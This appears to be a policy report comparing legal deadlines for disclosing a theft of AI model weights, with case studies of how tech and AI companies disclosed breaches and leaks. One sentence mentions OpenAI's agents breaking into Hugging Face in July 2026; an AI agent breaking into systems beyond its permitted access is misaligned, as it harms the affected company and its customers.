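State data laws generally make the exception depend on a criminal investigation, so a request to protect an intelligence source or avoid a diplomatic clash might not qualify. Illinois also requires the police to make the request in writing. California lets a company delay notifying people until the police say that doing so will no longer compromise the investigation, and sets no maximum like the SEC's 120 days.

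The three states' AI safety laws need an exception less because the reports are confidential. Investigators may still object, since state officials can pass the reports on. A conflicting federal contract can override California's law, but an agent's request by phone cannot.

European rules are the most likely source of conflicting instructions. Guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities allows a company to delay telling the people affected if law enforcement advises it and early notice would harm an investigation. The guidance doesn't extend this to the 72-hour report to the regulator. Suppose an intruder copied a publicly traded developer's newest model along with the conversations of its European users, and the FBI obtained a 30-day delay in notifying American investors so that it could seize the thief's server. The developer would still have to report to a European privacy regulator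 within 72 hours. If it had signed the EU's code, it would also have to report to the AI Office about the model.

The FBI might fear a leak from Europe, especially if it suspected a European state of the breach or if the evidence came from a secret source. The developer could ask the European officials for strict confidentiality and send a first report with as few details as the rules allow. It could also ask the FBI to put its request in writing, so that a regulator could at least see that the request was real. But the European regulators would not have to accept an American request as a reason for missing their deadlines.

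### Whether any AI developer has received a request

No AI developer is publicly known to have received a delay determination or an informal request to keep a breach quiet. According to public reports, OpenAI never told the FBI about the 2023 break-in at the company, so the FBI could hardly have asked it to stay silent.

The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that there were no formal delays in the past, since AT&T and F5 both mentioned theirs when they filed. It is poor evidence about informal requests, which companies have no duty to reveal, and about any formal delay still in effect. Item 1.05 has applied to Anthropic only since it listed in November 2026. If it had received a determination in early December, the public might not find out until April 2027.

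## The deadlines for one theft of model weights, counted under every rule

Reporting deadlines start at different moments and run for hours, days or business days, so this section compares them by counting them all for a single invented theft. The theft is the earlier example of the Monday-night alarm, with dates added. The victim is an American frontier developer that sells its models in Europe and has revenues well above $500 million.

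- On Monday 1 March 2027 its monitoring system flags an odd outbound transfer from a server that stores weights.
- On Thursday 4 March the security team reasonably believes that someone copied the weights.
- On Monday 15 March engineers confirm it.
- On Wednesday 17 March the company finds that the loss is material to investors.

Nobody is hurt, the intruder takes no customer data, and the company does no government work. The company takes 16 days from the alarm to decide that the theft is material, which is a realistic pace, since AT&T apparently took 17 in 2024.

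| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the news | Does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws | An incident that causes death or injury | None | Nobody | No |
| EU code of practice, if the company signed it | Awareness of the model's involvement, 4 March | 9 March | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No |
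| EU AI Act, if it did not sign | A serious incident | Probably none | Probably nobody | No |
| Form 8-K, if the company is listed | The finding of materiality, 17 March | 23 March | Investors | Yes |
| Form 8-K, if it is private | Nothing | None | Nobody | No |
| 2022 critical-infrastructure act, if the final rule is in force and resembles the draft | Reasonable belief, 4 March | 7 March | CISA | No |
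| FRONTIER Act, if enacted as introduced | Reasonable belief, 4 March | 7 March | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask | Only through anonymised yearly figures |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, if enacted as introduced | Knowledge or reasonable belief, 4 March | 11 March | Commerce Department | No |

The states drop out because nobody has been hurt, and confirming the theft on 15 March changes nothing.

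The company could still report the theft voluntarily, but the law does little to encourage it. California's reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, invites voluntary reports about models below the computing threshold, but not about incidents below the injury threshold. Its exemption from public-records requests covers reports of a "critical safety incident", and this theft isn't one. If a journalist requested the company's report, the state could withhold it only if another exemption applied.

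Under the EU code, the report due on 9 March would be the first of several. If the company filed it that day, the first two of the four-weekly updates that Samwald and colleagues require would be due by 6 April and 4 May. If the team discovered on 8 March that the intruder had copied a second model in the same way, it could add that to the first report, but the deadline would not change.

Form 8-K is due within four business days, not counting the day of the finding. Those days are 18, 19, 22 and 23 March, so investors would learn of the theft 22 days after the alarm and two weeks later than officials in Brussels.

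The dates under the two bills are hypothetical because neither has passed and both allow time for preparation. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department up to 180 days to build the system through which companies would file reports. That system would be certain to exist on 4 March 2027 only if the president had signed the bill by 5 September 2026. Moran's bill allows the same 180 days for deciding which developers it covers.

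The FRONTIER Act deadline could also fall earlier than 7 March, because the bill covers unauthorised access as well as copying. Suppose the team discovered on Wednesday that an intruder had used an employee's account to open the weights server, but not until Thursday that the intruder had taken a copy. The 72 hours would start on Wednesday and end on Saturday, since the bill makes no allowance for weekends.

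Seven days is likewise only the outer limit in Moran's bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Commerce Secretary would have to require faster reports where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A stolen model in unknown hands arguably presents such a risk. The Secretary would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. If the company filed on 11 March, they would know by 13 March, and the theft might not stay secret for long.

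The deadlines depend heavily on whether the company is publicly listed and whether it signed the code. A private developer that hadn't signed would have one possible deadline in March, for reporting to CISA, and none if the White House were still reviewing CISA's rule.

### How the dates move when the facts change

**European customers' data.** Suppose the team also finds on 4 March that the intruder copied conversations belonging to European users. The company must notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours, by Sunday 7 March. (The Commission has proposed 96 hours, which would move the deadline to Monday.) If the conversations are sensitive, the company must also tell the users without undue delay, perhaps long before it tells investors. But that notice is about the users' data, so the company could describe the break-in to thousands of Europeans without mentioning that the intruder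 also took its best model.

Once those notices go out, journalists will ask what else was taken. A listed company would find it hard to wait until 17 March to decide whether the theft was material while its share price moved on incomplete information.

**A defence contractor.** If the weights were on a system covered by the Defense Department's clause, the company would have 72 hours to report after discovering the incident. The clause includes potentially adverse effects, so a cautious contractor would count from Monday's alarm and report by Thursday 4 March. A less cautious one would count from Thursday, when the security team first believes the weights were stolen, and report by Sunday 7 March. If it reported that Sunday, it would have to keep copies of the affected systems for 90 days, until at least 5 June.

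If the weights were on an ordinary research server, the theft would normally trigger only the report a cleared contractor must make to the FBI on suspected espionage, which has no deadline set in days.

**A delay from the Attorney General.** The Attorney General's determination must reach the SEC by 23 March. The first postponement could last until 22 April, and the company should request any extension by 15 April. A second could last until 22 May, and a third, for national security only, until 21 July. If the FBI seized the thief's server and the Justice Department told the company on 30 March that the danger had passed, the filing would be due on 5 April.

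None of this changes the European deadlines. The company should call the FBI on 4 March because officials would then have 19 days to decide, compared with six if it called on 17 March.

On Monday 12 April, police trace an injury from poisoning to the stolen copy and tell the company, which had no earlier reason to suspect a link.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell the police or another suitable authority, if more people are in imminent danger (all three states) | 13 April |
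| Report to New York and to Illinois | 15 April |
| Amend the Form 8-K, if the injury adds a material effect the company couldn't describe before | 16 April |
| Report to the AI Office under the code, if the victim died | 22 April |
| Report to the AI Office under the code, if the victim survived with serious harm | 27 April |
| Report to California | 27 April |

New York's date is based on the 72-hour deadline in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and California's on that state's 15-day deadline. California would receive the report 54 days after the company first believed its weights had been stolen.

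The safer reading of the EU code is that serious harm has its own deadline, though a signatory might argue that the injury can go in its next four-weekly update, which could come as late as 4 May. For developers that never signed, the injury removes most of the doubt about whether the AI Act itself requires a report, since the Act lists serious harm to a person's health.

### A repeat of OpenAI's 2023 breach

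Suppose that on the same dates an intruder copies design discussions from OpenAI's staff forum, as one did in 2023, but does not take the weights. OpenAI has signed the EU code and sells to the Pentagon, but it is still a private company.

Almost no deadlines would apply to a theft of staff posts. The state laws, the EU code and both bills probably would not cover it, and the Defense Department's clause and the privacy laws would matter only if the posts held information that they protect. If OpenAI had gone public by then, it would have to determine whether the loss was material, and for a company worth over a trillion dollars it could easily be immaterial.

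The critical-infrastructure act is the most likely to apply. CISA's draft rule requires a report if the loss of confidentiality was substantial, whatever the intruder took, so OpenAI might have to report by 7 March. It could argue that losing some forum posts was not substantial. That duty was not yet in force in 2023, so no rule in the table would have set a deadline then.

### Where a company can gain time

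The easiest date to move is the date on which the company finds the theft material. If it had done so on 4 March, when it already believed that its most valuable asset had been stolen, the Form 8-K would have been due on 10 March. Waiting until 17 March gave it 13 more days to file. F5's 2025 filing dates suggest that it took at least 30 days to make the same finding. At that pace, this company would decide on 31 March and file on 6 April.

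The SEC forbids unreasonable delay, but a company can still take time to estimate carefully who the thief is, what a rival could do with the model, and how customers might react. Besides the postponed committee meeting, the SEC's 2023 release gives another example of unreasonable delay, in which a company rewrites its incident procedures during an incident to give itself more time. A slow procedure adopted years before the incident is much harder to challenge.

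For the first two weeks, the company's internal notes might say "anomalous transfer, under investigation" and never "theft". If 15 March therefore counted as the date of belief, every deadline that runs from 4 March would fall 11 days later: the EU report on 20 March, the FRONTIER Act report on 18 March and the report under Moran's bill on 22 March.

Whether this works depends on small differences in wording. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act start the clock when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", whatever the company calls those facts. Moran's bill starts it when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes", which gives a lawyer more room to argue that nobody had yet formed the belief. California's term, "discovering", is looser still.

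New York's text is also unclear about when the deadline starts. It allows 72 hours from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" 72 hours from learning enough to believe it, without saying that the earlier date governs. If police had shared their suspicions about the poisoning on 8 April, a company could claim that its 72 hours still ran from its own determination on 12 April. A court would probably reject this, because a determination almost always comes after a reasonable belief, so the second trigger would have almost no effect.

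Sorting alarms offers an earlier opportunity for delay. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to make sure their procedures can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident, so they can meet New York's deadline. This is sensible, but a tired engineer could use the same step to file an awkward alarm as a bug, and it might then go unexamined for a week.

**Routing the inquiry through lawyers.** Companies often have outside lawyers hire the forensic investigators, so that the findings go to the lawyers and the company can claim legal privilege, the right to keep such communications out of court. Companies have good reasons to do this when lawsuits are likely. The reporting deadlines still run, because what a company's engineers and investigators know generally counts as the company's knowledge. But the arrangement can delay the first written conclusion and later hide when it was written.

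Legal privilege covers advice and communications, not facts, so a server log does not become privileged merely because a lawyer asked to see it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach, largely because the bank would have commissioned similar work for business reasons anyway. Under Moran's bill, reporting to the government would not waive privilege, which would remove one excuse for waiting.

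If poor logs kept the team from learning more than Monday's alarm showed, the team would have no reasonable belief that a breach had occurred, nothing to confirm and nothing to assess for materiality, so most of the deadlines in the table would never start. Poor logs give a company more time than any careful wording can.

Samwald and colleagues' chapter has signatories track relevant information in advance, because evidence of an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company becomes aware of it. A signatory with no logs on its weights server would therefore struggle to claim it had kept its commitments, even if it honestly knew nothing of the theft. The security standard attached to the Defense Department's clause also requires audit logs on covered systems. The American AI safety laws are weaker on logging, because they let a large developer decide how much to promise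 about it in its published framework.

### The records that would show what happened

California, New York and Illinois require a report to give the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it, so an official can't tell from the report whether the company met the deadline. The EU code's list for the first report also omits the date the company became aware, although the required description of the chain of events might indicate it. Moran's bill does require the discovery date, or an approximate period, which would make the deadline far easier to check.

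A reviewer of the March 2027 theft would want to see:

- the original alert, with its ticket, severity ratings and every later change to them;
- the logs from the weights server and the network, along with the logging and deletion settings before and after 1 March;
- messages among the responders, and the times at which they woke or called their managers;
- earlier drafts of the incident summary, since an edit from "exfiltration" to "anomaly" on 5 March would need explaining;
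- the incident procedure in force on 1 March and any version adopted since;
- the disclosure committee's calendar, including meetings that someone moved or cancelled;
- the lawyers' and investigators' engagement letters, the budget that paid for them, and a list of everyone who received the findings;
- notices to the board, the insurer and the cloud provider;
- any ban on employees trading the company's shares.

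Some of these are useful because people wrote them for another purpose. An insurer usually wants prompt notice of a possible claim, so the finance department may have described a theft to the insurer while the security team was still calling it an anomaly. A trading ban on 5 March would suggest that someone already thought the news could move the share price. It wouldn't prove that the company had decided the theft was material, because careful companies impose these bans early.

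The reviewer should also compare what the company told different authorities. If it wrote to the AI Office on 9 March that someone had probably exfiltrated its weights, it could not credibly tell an American agency that it did not believe this until 15 March. But these reports are confidential and the agencies have no general duty to share them, so someone would have to request both to find the contradiction.

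Few recipients of the reports could demand all this. The SEC can issue subpoenas to a listed company, and the European Commission can require information. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Secretary inspect records, take testimony under oath and order a company to produce material it had left out. California's emergency office can only review the form it receives, so any challenge to a doubtful date would have to come from the state's Attorney General, through an investigation or a lawsuit.

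## How large technology companies have chosen to disclose state intrusions

Reporting deadlines explain only part of what companies do after a break-in, because some have announced intrusions that no law required them to disclose. The table lists six cases in which a technology company said that a foreign state or hackers in a particular country had broken into its systems.

| Company | Break-in began | Company learned of it | Public announcement | Whom it blamed | Did a law require the announcement? |
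|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Not stated | Mid-December 2009 | 12 January 2010 | Attackers in China | No |
| FireEye | Not stated | Not stated | 8 December 2020 | An unnamed state | No specific rule |
| Microsoft | By 15 May 2023 | 16 June 2023 | 11 July 2023 | A group based in China | Probably not |
| Cloudflare | 14 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 | 1 February 2024 | An unnamed state | Probably not |
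| Microsoft | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | A Russian state-sponsored group | Unclear |
| F5 | Not stated | 9 August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | An unnamed state | Yes |

These cases can't show how often companies stay silent, because a silent company would appear here only if someone else exposed it. In June 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, which investigates such break-ins, said that hackers linked to China were the biggest espionage threat to technology companies and that AI firms were among the high-value targets. It did not name the companies the hackers had targeted, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says*.

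### Google and the other victims of 2009

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), a blog post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that some of the company's intellectual property had been stolen in an attack "originating from China". Google said the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, which it was notifying, and that a main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human-rights activists. According to Google, the attackers got into two accounts and saw only details such as subject lines.

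In its post, Google did not directly accuse the Chinese government, and *Google's New Approach* (Villeneuve, 2010) noted the next day that the government's role was unclear. But Google also said in the post that it would no longer censor its Chinese search results, which strongly implied that it blamed the government. In March it began sending users in mainland China to its uncensored Hong Kong site (Adweek, *Google Explains Redirection in China to Google.com.hk*). Google lost most of its search business in the country as a result.

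Drummond called the announcement an "unusual step" and justified it by the importance of security, human rights and free speech. He mentioned the stolen intellectual property only briefly, without saying what it was. Fourteen years later, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, gave more detail in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board said the group behind the attack had looked for the source code that controls account logins, the engineers who worked on it, and the places where companies kept their cryptographic keys.

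The board's report, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, names Yahoo, Adobe, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley as other victims of the campaign, known as Operation Aurora. It describes Google as the only company that confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. Adobe did announce a "sophisticated, coordinated attack" on the same day as Google, but it named no country. The public learned of the attack on Morgan Stanley a year later, when hackers published the emails of a security firm that had worked for the bank.

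These companies probably had no legal duty to announce the theft of trade secrets, and they haven't explained their silence in detail. Several did business in China, and Google was withholding their names. Unlike Google, they had not decided to leave a market, so they had no exit to explain by announcing the theft. Nothing public suggests that a regulator punished any of them for not disclosing the campaign.

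### Companies that sell security

FireEye, a company that others hired after break-ins, announced in December 2020 that hackers had stolen its "red team" tools, which imitate real attackers to test customers' defences. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, blamed "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities". RFE/RL's *U.S. Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Hit By 'Nation-State' Attack, Russia Suspected* (2020) noted that he didn't say when the company had detected the attack. Outsiders therefore could not judge how prompt the announcement was.

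According to SiliconANGLE (2020), FireEye released more than 300 countermeasures against its stolen tools because it didn't know whether the thief would use or publish them. That uncertainty was also a reason to disclose the theft, since FireEye would have had to explain its silence if the tools had turned up in an attack on a customer.

FireEye's shares fell by as much as 9.8 per cent after it disclosed the hack (Sebenius, 2020, *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*), but by the end of the month they were above their earlier price. An outside expert quoted by Nakashima and Marks in the Washington Post called the company's transparency impressive. While investigating its own breach, FireEye also found the tampered SolarWinds update. It announced this five days after its first statement, and that announcement did more for other victims than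 any other disclosure in the table.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, came closest to a purely voluntary disclosure. The intruder got in with credentials stolen in an earlier breach at Okta, a company that manages logins. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admitted that Cloudflare had failed to replace four of the stolen credentials because it wrongly believed they were unused.

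The intruder viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and prepared 76 of them for copying. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies had left its network, so it treated them as stolen. It then:

- replaced more than 5,000 credentials;
- examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder;
- reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network;
- replaced equipment in a Brazilian data centre that the intruder had tried and failed to enter.

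Cloudflare announced the break-in 70 days after discovering it and one day after CrowdStrike finished an independent investigation. It also published the intruder's network addresses so that other companies affected by the Okta breach could search their own logs.

The announcement was also good advertising, because Prince and colleagues credited Cloudflare's own security products with keeping the intruder away from customer data. They also said the loss of code worried them less than it would worry some companies, because Cloudflare runs its software itself instead of distributing it and had already published much of the code.

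Some security companies disclose less. Trellix, which grew out of a merger involving FireEye, announced in May 2026 that someone had accessed part of its source code. It had told the police but did not say who was responsible or how long they had had access, according to *Trellix Confirms Source Code Breach With Unauthorized Repository Access* (The Hacker News, 2026). Its investigation was still under way, so it may have been able to say little with confidence.

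### Microsoft's wrong explanation

In 2023 a Chinese espionage group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, forged login tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret that lets a system prove it issued a token. The group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

The State Department detected the intrusion and told Microsoft on 16 June. Ten days later Microsoft realised that someone was using its key, and it told the public on 11 July. That was fairly quick for an investigation of this size, although Microsoft would have struggled to keep the intrusion secret because its customers had discovered it. Microsoft was slower to share information with CISA because it wanted to be more certain first. It also named the Commerce Department in its announcement without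 warning the department beforehand.

The announcement did not explain how the group had obtained the key. On 6 September Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that a system had crashed in 2021 and saved a copy of its memory with the key inside. Staff had moved that file to a less protected network, and the group had reached it through an engineer's account.

Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a file containing the key. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but left the post unchanged. When the board asked about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It also argued that the errors were "not material". It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing it.

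The board rightly disagreed that the errors were immaterial. Customers who believed Microsoft knew how the group had taken the key could assume that it had closed the gap, when the group might still have had a way in and might have taken other keys. By the end of the board's review, Microsoft still could not say how or when the group had obtained the key, partly because it lacked the logs. Microsoft would have helped customers more in September by saying it didn't know than by giving a plausible explanation.

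The board made nonbinding recommendations that American cloud companies state what they don't know during an investigation, promptly correct significant errors, and report any suspected state intrusion to the US government, even where no law requires it. The board had questioned Microsoft repeatedly before the company issued its correction, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025. The ROOT CAUSE Act, if Congress passed it, would create another board that could do similar work.

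### Disclosure with a legal duty close behind

In its next announcement, on 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) said that Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored group, had taken emails from senior leaders and from security and legal staff. Microsoft presented the announcement as part of its commitment to "responsible transparency", but the disclosure was probably less generous than it looked.

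Microsoft detected the attack on Friday 12 January and disclosed it on 19 January, which was the fourth business day after detection because the following Monday was a public holiday. According to the filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), Microsoft had not yet decided whether the incident was material, so the SEC's four-business-day deadline had not started and the company could legally have waited longer. But the disclosure would have met the deadline even if it were counted from detection, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

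Microsoft said in January that it had no evidence of access to source code or AI systems. Seven weeks later, Microsoft (2024) announced that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source-code repositories and internal systems. The emails contained passwords or similar secrets, including some that customers had sent. Microsoft did not repeat its earlier assurance about AI systems, which leaves open whether the group reached them but is not evidence that it did.

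An early announcement may be accurate when it is made but out of date a few weeks later. An AI developer that discovers that an intruder has stolen its email could truthfully announce that its model weights are safe while the intruder is searching the messages for a way to reach the weights.

F5 disclosed an intrusion in 2025, as the SEC rule required, after the Justice Department had postponed the disclosure. F5 attributed the intrusion to a state but did not name the state. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, investigators later linked it to an espionage group based in China.

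Press reports can also force a company to disclose an incident. In November 2026 the German software company SAP confirmed suspicious activity only after the magazine Der Spiegel had reported a break-in (Antoniuk, 2026, *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach*). SAP had warned its employees several days earlier. It did not say who was responsible, and no public evidence yet shows that a state was.

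### Why these companies spoke

In most of these cases, customers or other companies could act on the news. F5's customers could install updates, and Cloudflare's fellow victims could search their logs. Google's post included general security advice for its users, though this can't have been its main purpose.

Most of these companies would also have found it hard to keep the intrusions secret. The State Department knew about Storm-0558 before Microsoft did. Google had told more than twenty other companies that they were victims, and any of them might have made the attack public. Whoever stole FireEye's tools could have published them at any time. Cloudflare faced less of this pressure, which is one reason its disclosure looks the most voluntary.

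FireEye and Cloudflare could also use an embarrassing break-in to show their competence, because detecting skilled intruders is part of what they sell. This only works if the company caught the intruder reasonably early and can describe what happened. Disclosure would be much less flattering for a company that learned of a theft from the FBI a year later.

Blaming a state may also help a company because being breached by a foreign intelligence service looks less careless than being breached by a teenager. That gives the company some reason to exaggerate the intruder's skill, so a claim of a "sophisticated" attacker deserves some scepticism when it comes without evidence. Naming the country is riskier, and only Google and Microsoft did so. It helped Microsoft that it was already tracking both groups. Google accepted a large commercial loss, but it had been uneasy about censoring its search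 results for years.

### How far this applies to stolen weights

Most of these motives would be weak if a state copied an AI developer's weights and touched nothing else. Customers would have nothing to fix. The state would have little reason to publish the model, since secrecy would preserve the state's advantage. The developer's sales might not suffer unless it announced the theft.

A developer could still help others by describing how the intruder got in, as Cloudflare did, so that rival laboratories could check their own systems. It might also give cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the stolen weights, although a thief could defeat a simple fingerprint by slightly altering them. But the developer could do both in private. Google notified the other Aurora victims directly, so they could start investigating without a blog post. These practical benefits therefore support a confidential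 report or warning more strongly than a public announcement.

Cloudflare's example is also less encouraging than it first appears. The company could treat the loss of its code calmly because the code was of limited use to anyone else. Stolen model weights would be useful to others, so admitting their loss would be far more damaging, and a developer that had promised to guard a dangerous model would be admitting that it had failed to do so.

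Political aims might still lead an AI company to disclose a theft, as they did for Google. A company that wants tighter restrictions on China could cite a Chinese theft to support its case. Anthropic has already publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for misusing Claude Code, though admitting a theft would be harder than reporting misuse.

The closest precedent for the theft of model weights may be the other companies hacked alongside Google in 2009. Foreign spies stole valuable secrets from them, their customers suffered no obvious harm, and most of them did not disclose the breach. The SEC rule might now force a publicly traded developer to disclose such a theft, but a private developer is in much the same position as those companies were.

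## How AI companies have responded to leaks and data exposures

Most leaks at AI companies have been less serious than the state break-ins at Google and Microsoft. The table lists ten cases between March 2023 and November 2026 in which an AI company's data, code or models reached people who weren't supposed to have them. Several resulted from a software bug or a file that someone published by mistake, with no hacker involved.

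| Case | What got out | Who noticed | Time until the company's public statement | Did the company speak first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Titles of users' chats and some payment details | Some users could see the titles | 2 days for the titles; later that week for the payment details | Only about the payment details |
| Meta, March 2023 | Weights of the LLaMA models | Users of the forum 4chan | About 4 days | No |
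| Mistral, January 2024 | Weights of an older model | Users of 4chan and X | 3 days | No |
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Customers' passwords and keys | The company | At most 4 days | Yes |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Chat logs and keys | Outside researchers | The researchers made the announcement | No |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and rough locations | Its supplier, Mixpanel | 1 day after OpenAI received the stolen data | Yes |
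| Anthropic, 26 March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Outsiders, who included journalists | Same day | No |
| Anthropic, 31 March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code | An outside researcher | Same day | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model, Mythos | Journalists | 14 days after the access began | No |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Customers' data and, in some cases, partly built models | Not stated | At most 16 days for the second of two breaches | Apparently |

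### Quick notices about personal data

On 20 March 2023, a change to OpenAI's servers set off a bug in open-source software that the company used to store user information temporarily. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the next person could receive the data meant for the first. Some people saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), a log on its status page, described an outage and a loss of conversation history. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted on 22 March that users had seen each other's chat titles, according to TechRadar's *It wasn't just you, ChatGPT just fixed a 'significant' bug*. Later that week OpenAI said the bug might also have shown strangers the payment details of 1.2 per cent of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, addresses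 and the last four digits of credit cards. The company apologised, notified the affected users and explained the bug in technical detail.

That same spring, OpenAI told nobody outside the company about the break-in at its staff forum, but it gave the public a full account of the bug, even though it believed that very few people had seen anyone's payment details. The difference fits the executives' focus on customer information, but OpenAI could hardly have hidden a bug that users had seen on their own screens.

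Hugging Face is a better test because few outsiders could have known about its breach. In the week of 27 May 2024 it detected unauthorised access to Spaces, a service on which people run small AI applications. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, the company said it suspected that the intruder had reached some of the passwords and keys those applications use. SC Media reported that Hugging Face cancelled a number of the keys and emailed their owners before publishing the disclosure that Friday. The company also told the police and data-protection authorities.

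It therefore announced its suspicion without waiting for proof, and it was similarly quick in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke in. Speed mattered because customers needed to replace their keys before someone else used them.

OpenAI was quick to notify users of a breach at Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website, once it had the affected data. Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had copied customer information, and it gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) the next day, 17 days after Mixpanel's discovery. OpenAI warned users to watch for fraudulent emails and said it had stopped using Mixpanel. It had learned earlier that Mixpanel was investigating, but didn't say when.

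The first version of the notice said the breach affected users of OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models. On 19 December, 23 days later, OpenAI added that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it had already notified those users in the original round, so the correction mattered mainly to other readers of the notice.

Companies that expose personal data don't always announce it promptly. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. According to Wiz, it held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and took only minutes to find. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch, but the public learned of the exposure from Wiz on 29 January (Crouse, 2025, *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That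 Exposed Chat History*). Wiz's post includes no comment from DeepSeek. Closing the database prevented further access, but users couldn't tell from that whether someone else had already copied their conversations.

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026. Later that month, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and on 24 October they used this access to reach more customer data. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks published an updated notice on 9 November and had notified all affected customers.

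Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was one of Fireworks AI's customers. The attackers obtained chats belonging to about 1 per cent of Notion's users, according to UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. Notion stopped using Fireworks on 3 November and published its own notice. Many of the affected users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

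### Statements after outsiders had spoken

Anthropic had three exposures within a month in spring 2026, and outsiders made all of them public.

In the first exposure, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them, because the system that stored content for its website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Fortune magazine told Anthropic on 26 March, and the company closed the gap and commented the same day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Anthropic blamed "human error" and described the material as "early drafts of content considered for publication". That description was reasonable for most of the files, which were old images and logos, but one draft announced Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered its most capable yet and an unprecedented cybersecurity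 risk.

Five days later, security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that the latest release of Claude Code included a file that exposed its full source code, about 500,000 lines. He posted the discovery on X, and people had copied the code to several public sites within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The leak didn't include model weights, but it revealed the software that directs how the model uses other tools, which a competitor could study.

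Anthropic said the leak of its AI coding tool's source code was "human error, not a security breach", and that no sensitive customer data was involved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). An outside expert thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks, but Anthropic denied this. The code of an early version of the tool had also leaked in February 2025.

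Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and limited access to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access the same day, which Bloomberg revealed on 21 April. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. It had learned those names from data stolen from Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI systems.

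The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence the access went further. Fortune (2026) said the group could still use the model at that point.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic knew about the access before journalists called. The group reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention. If Anthropic hadn't noticed, it had nothing to disclose during those two weeks, but this would raise doubts about how well it monitored a model it considered too dangerous to release widely.

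The table may overstate how common outside pressure is. Anyone can spot a file on the public internet, but usually only the company can see that someone has copied a file from an internal server, and it may not disclose the copying. Same-day statements are also weak evidence of openness, since they show how fast a press office answers a journalist, not what the company would have said unprompted.

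Hugging Face, Fireworks and OpenAI (about Mixpanel and the payment details) announced exposures that affected their customers before outsiders did. No AI company in the ten cases volunteered that it had lost only its own secrets. OpenAI's disclosure of a recording device in October 2026 is a doubtful exception, since there had already been an arrest.

### How companies describe lost models and code

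Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. A week later someone posted a link to the complete weights on 4chan. Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak in its statement to Vice on 7 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Meta as saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Meta also asked websites to remove copies.

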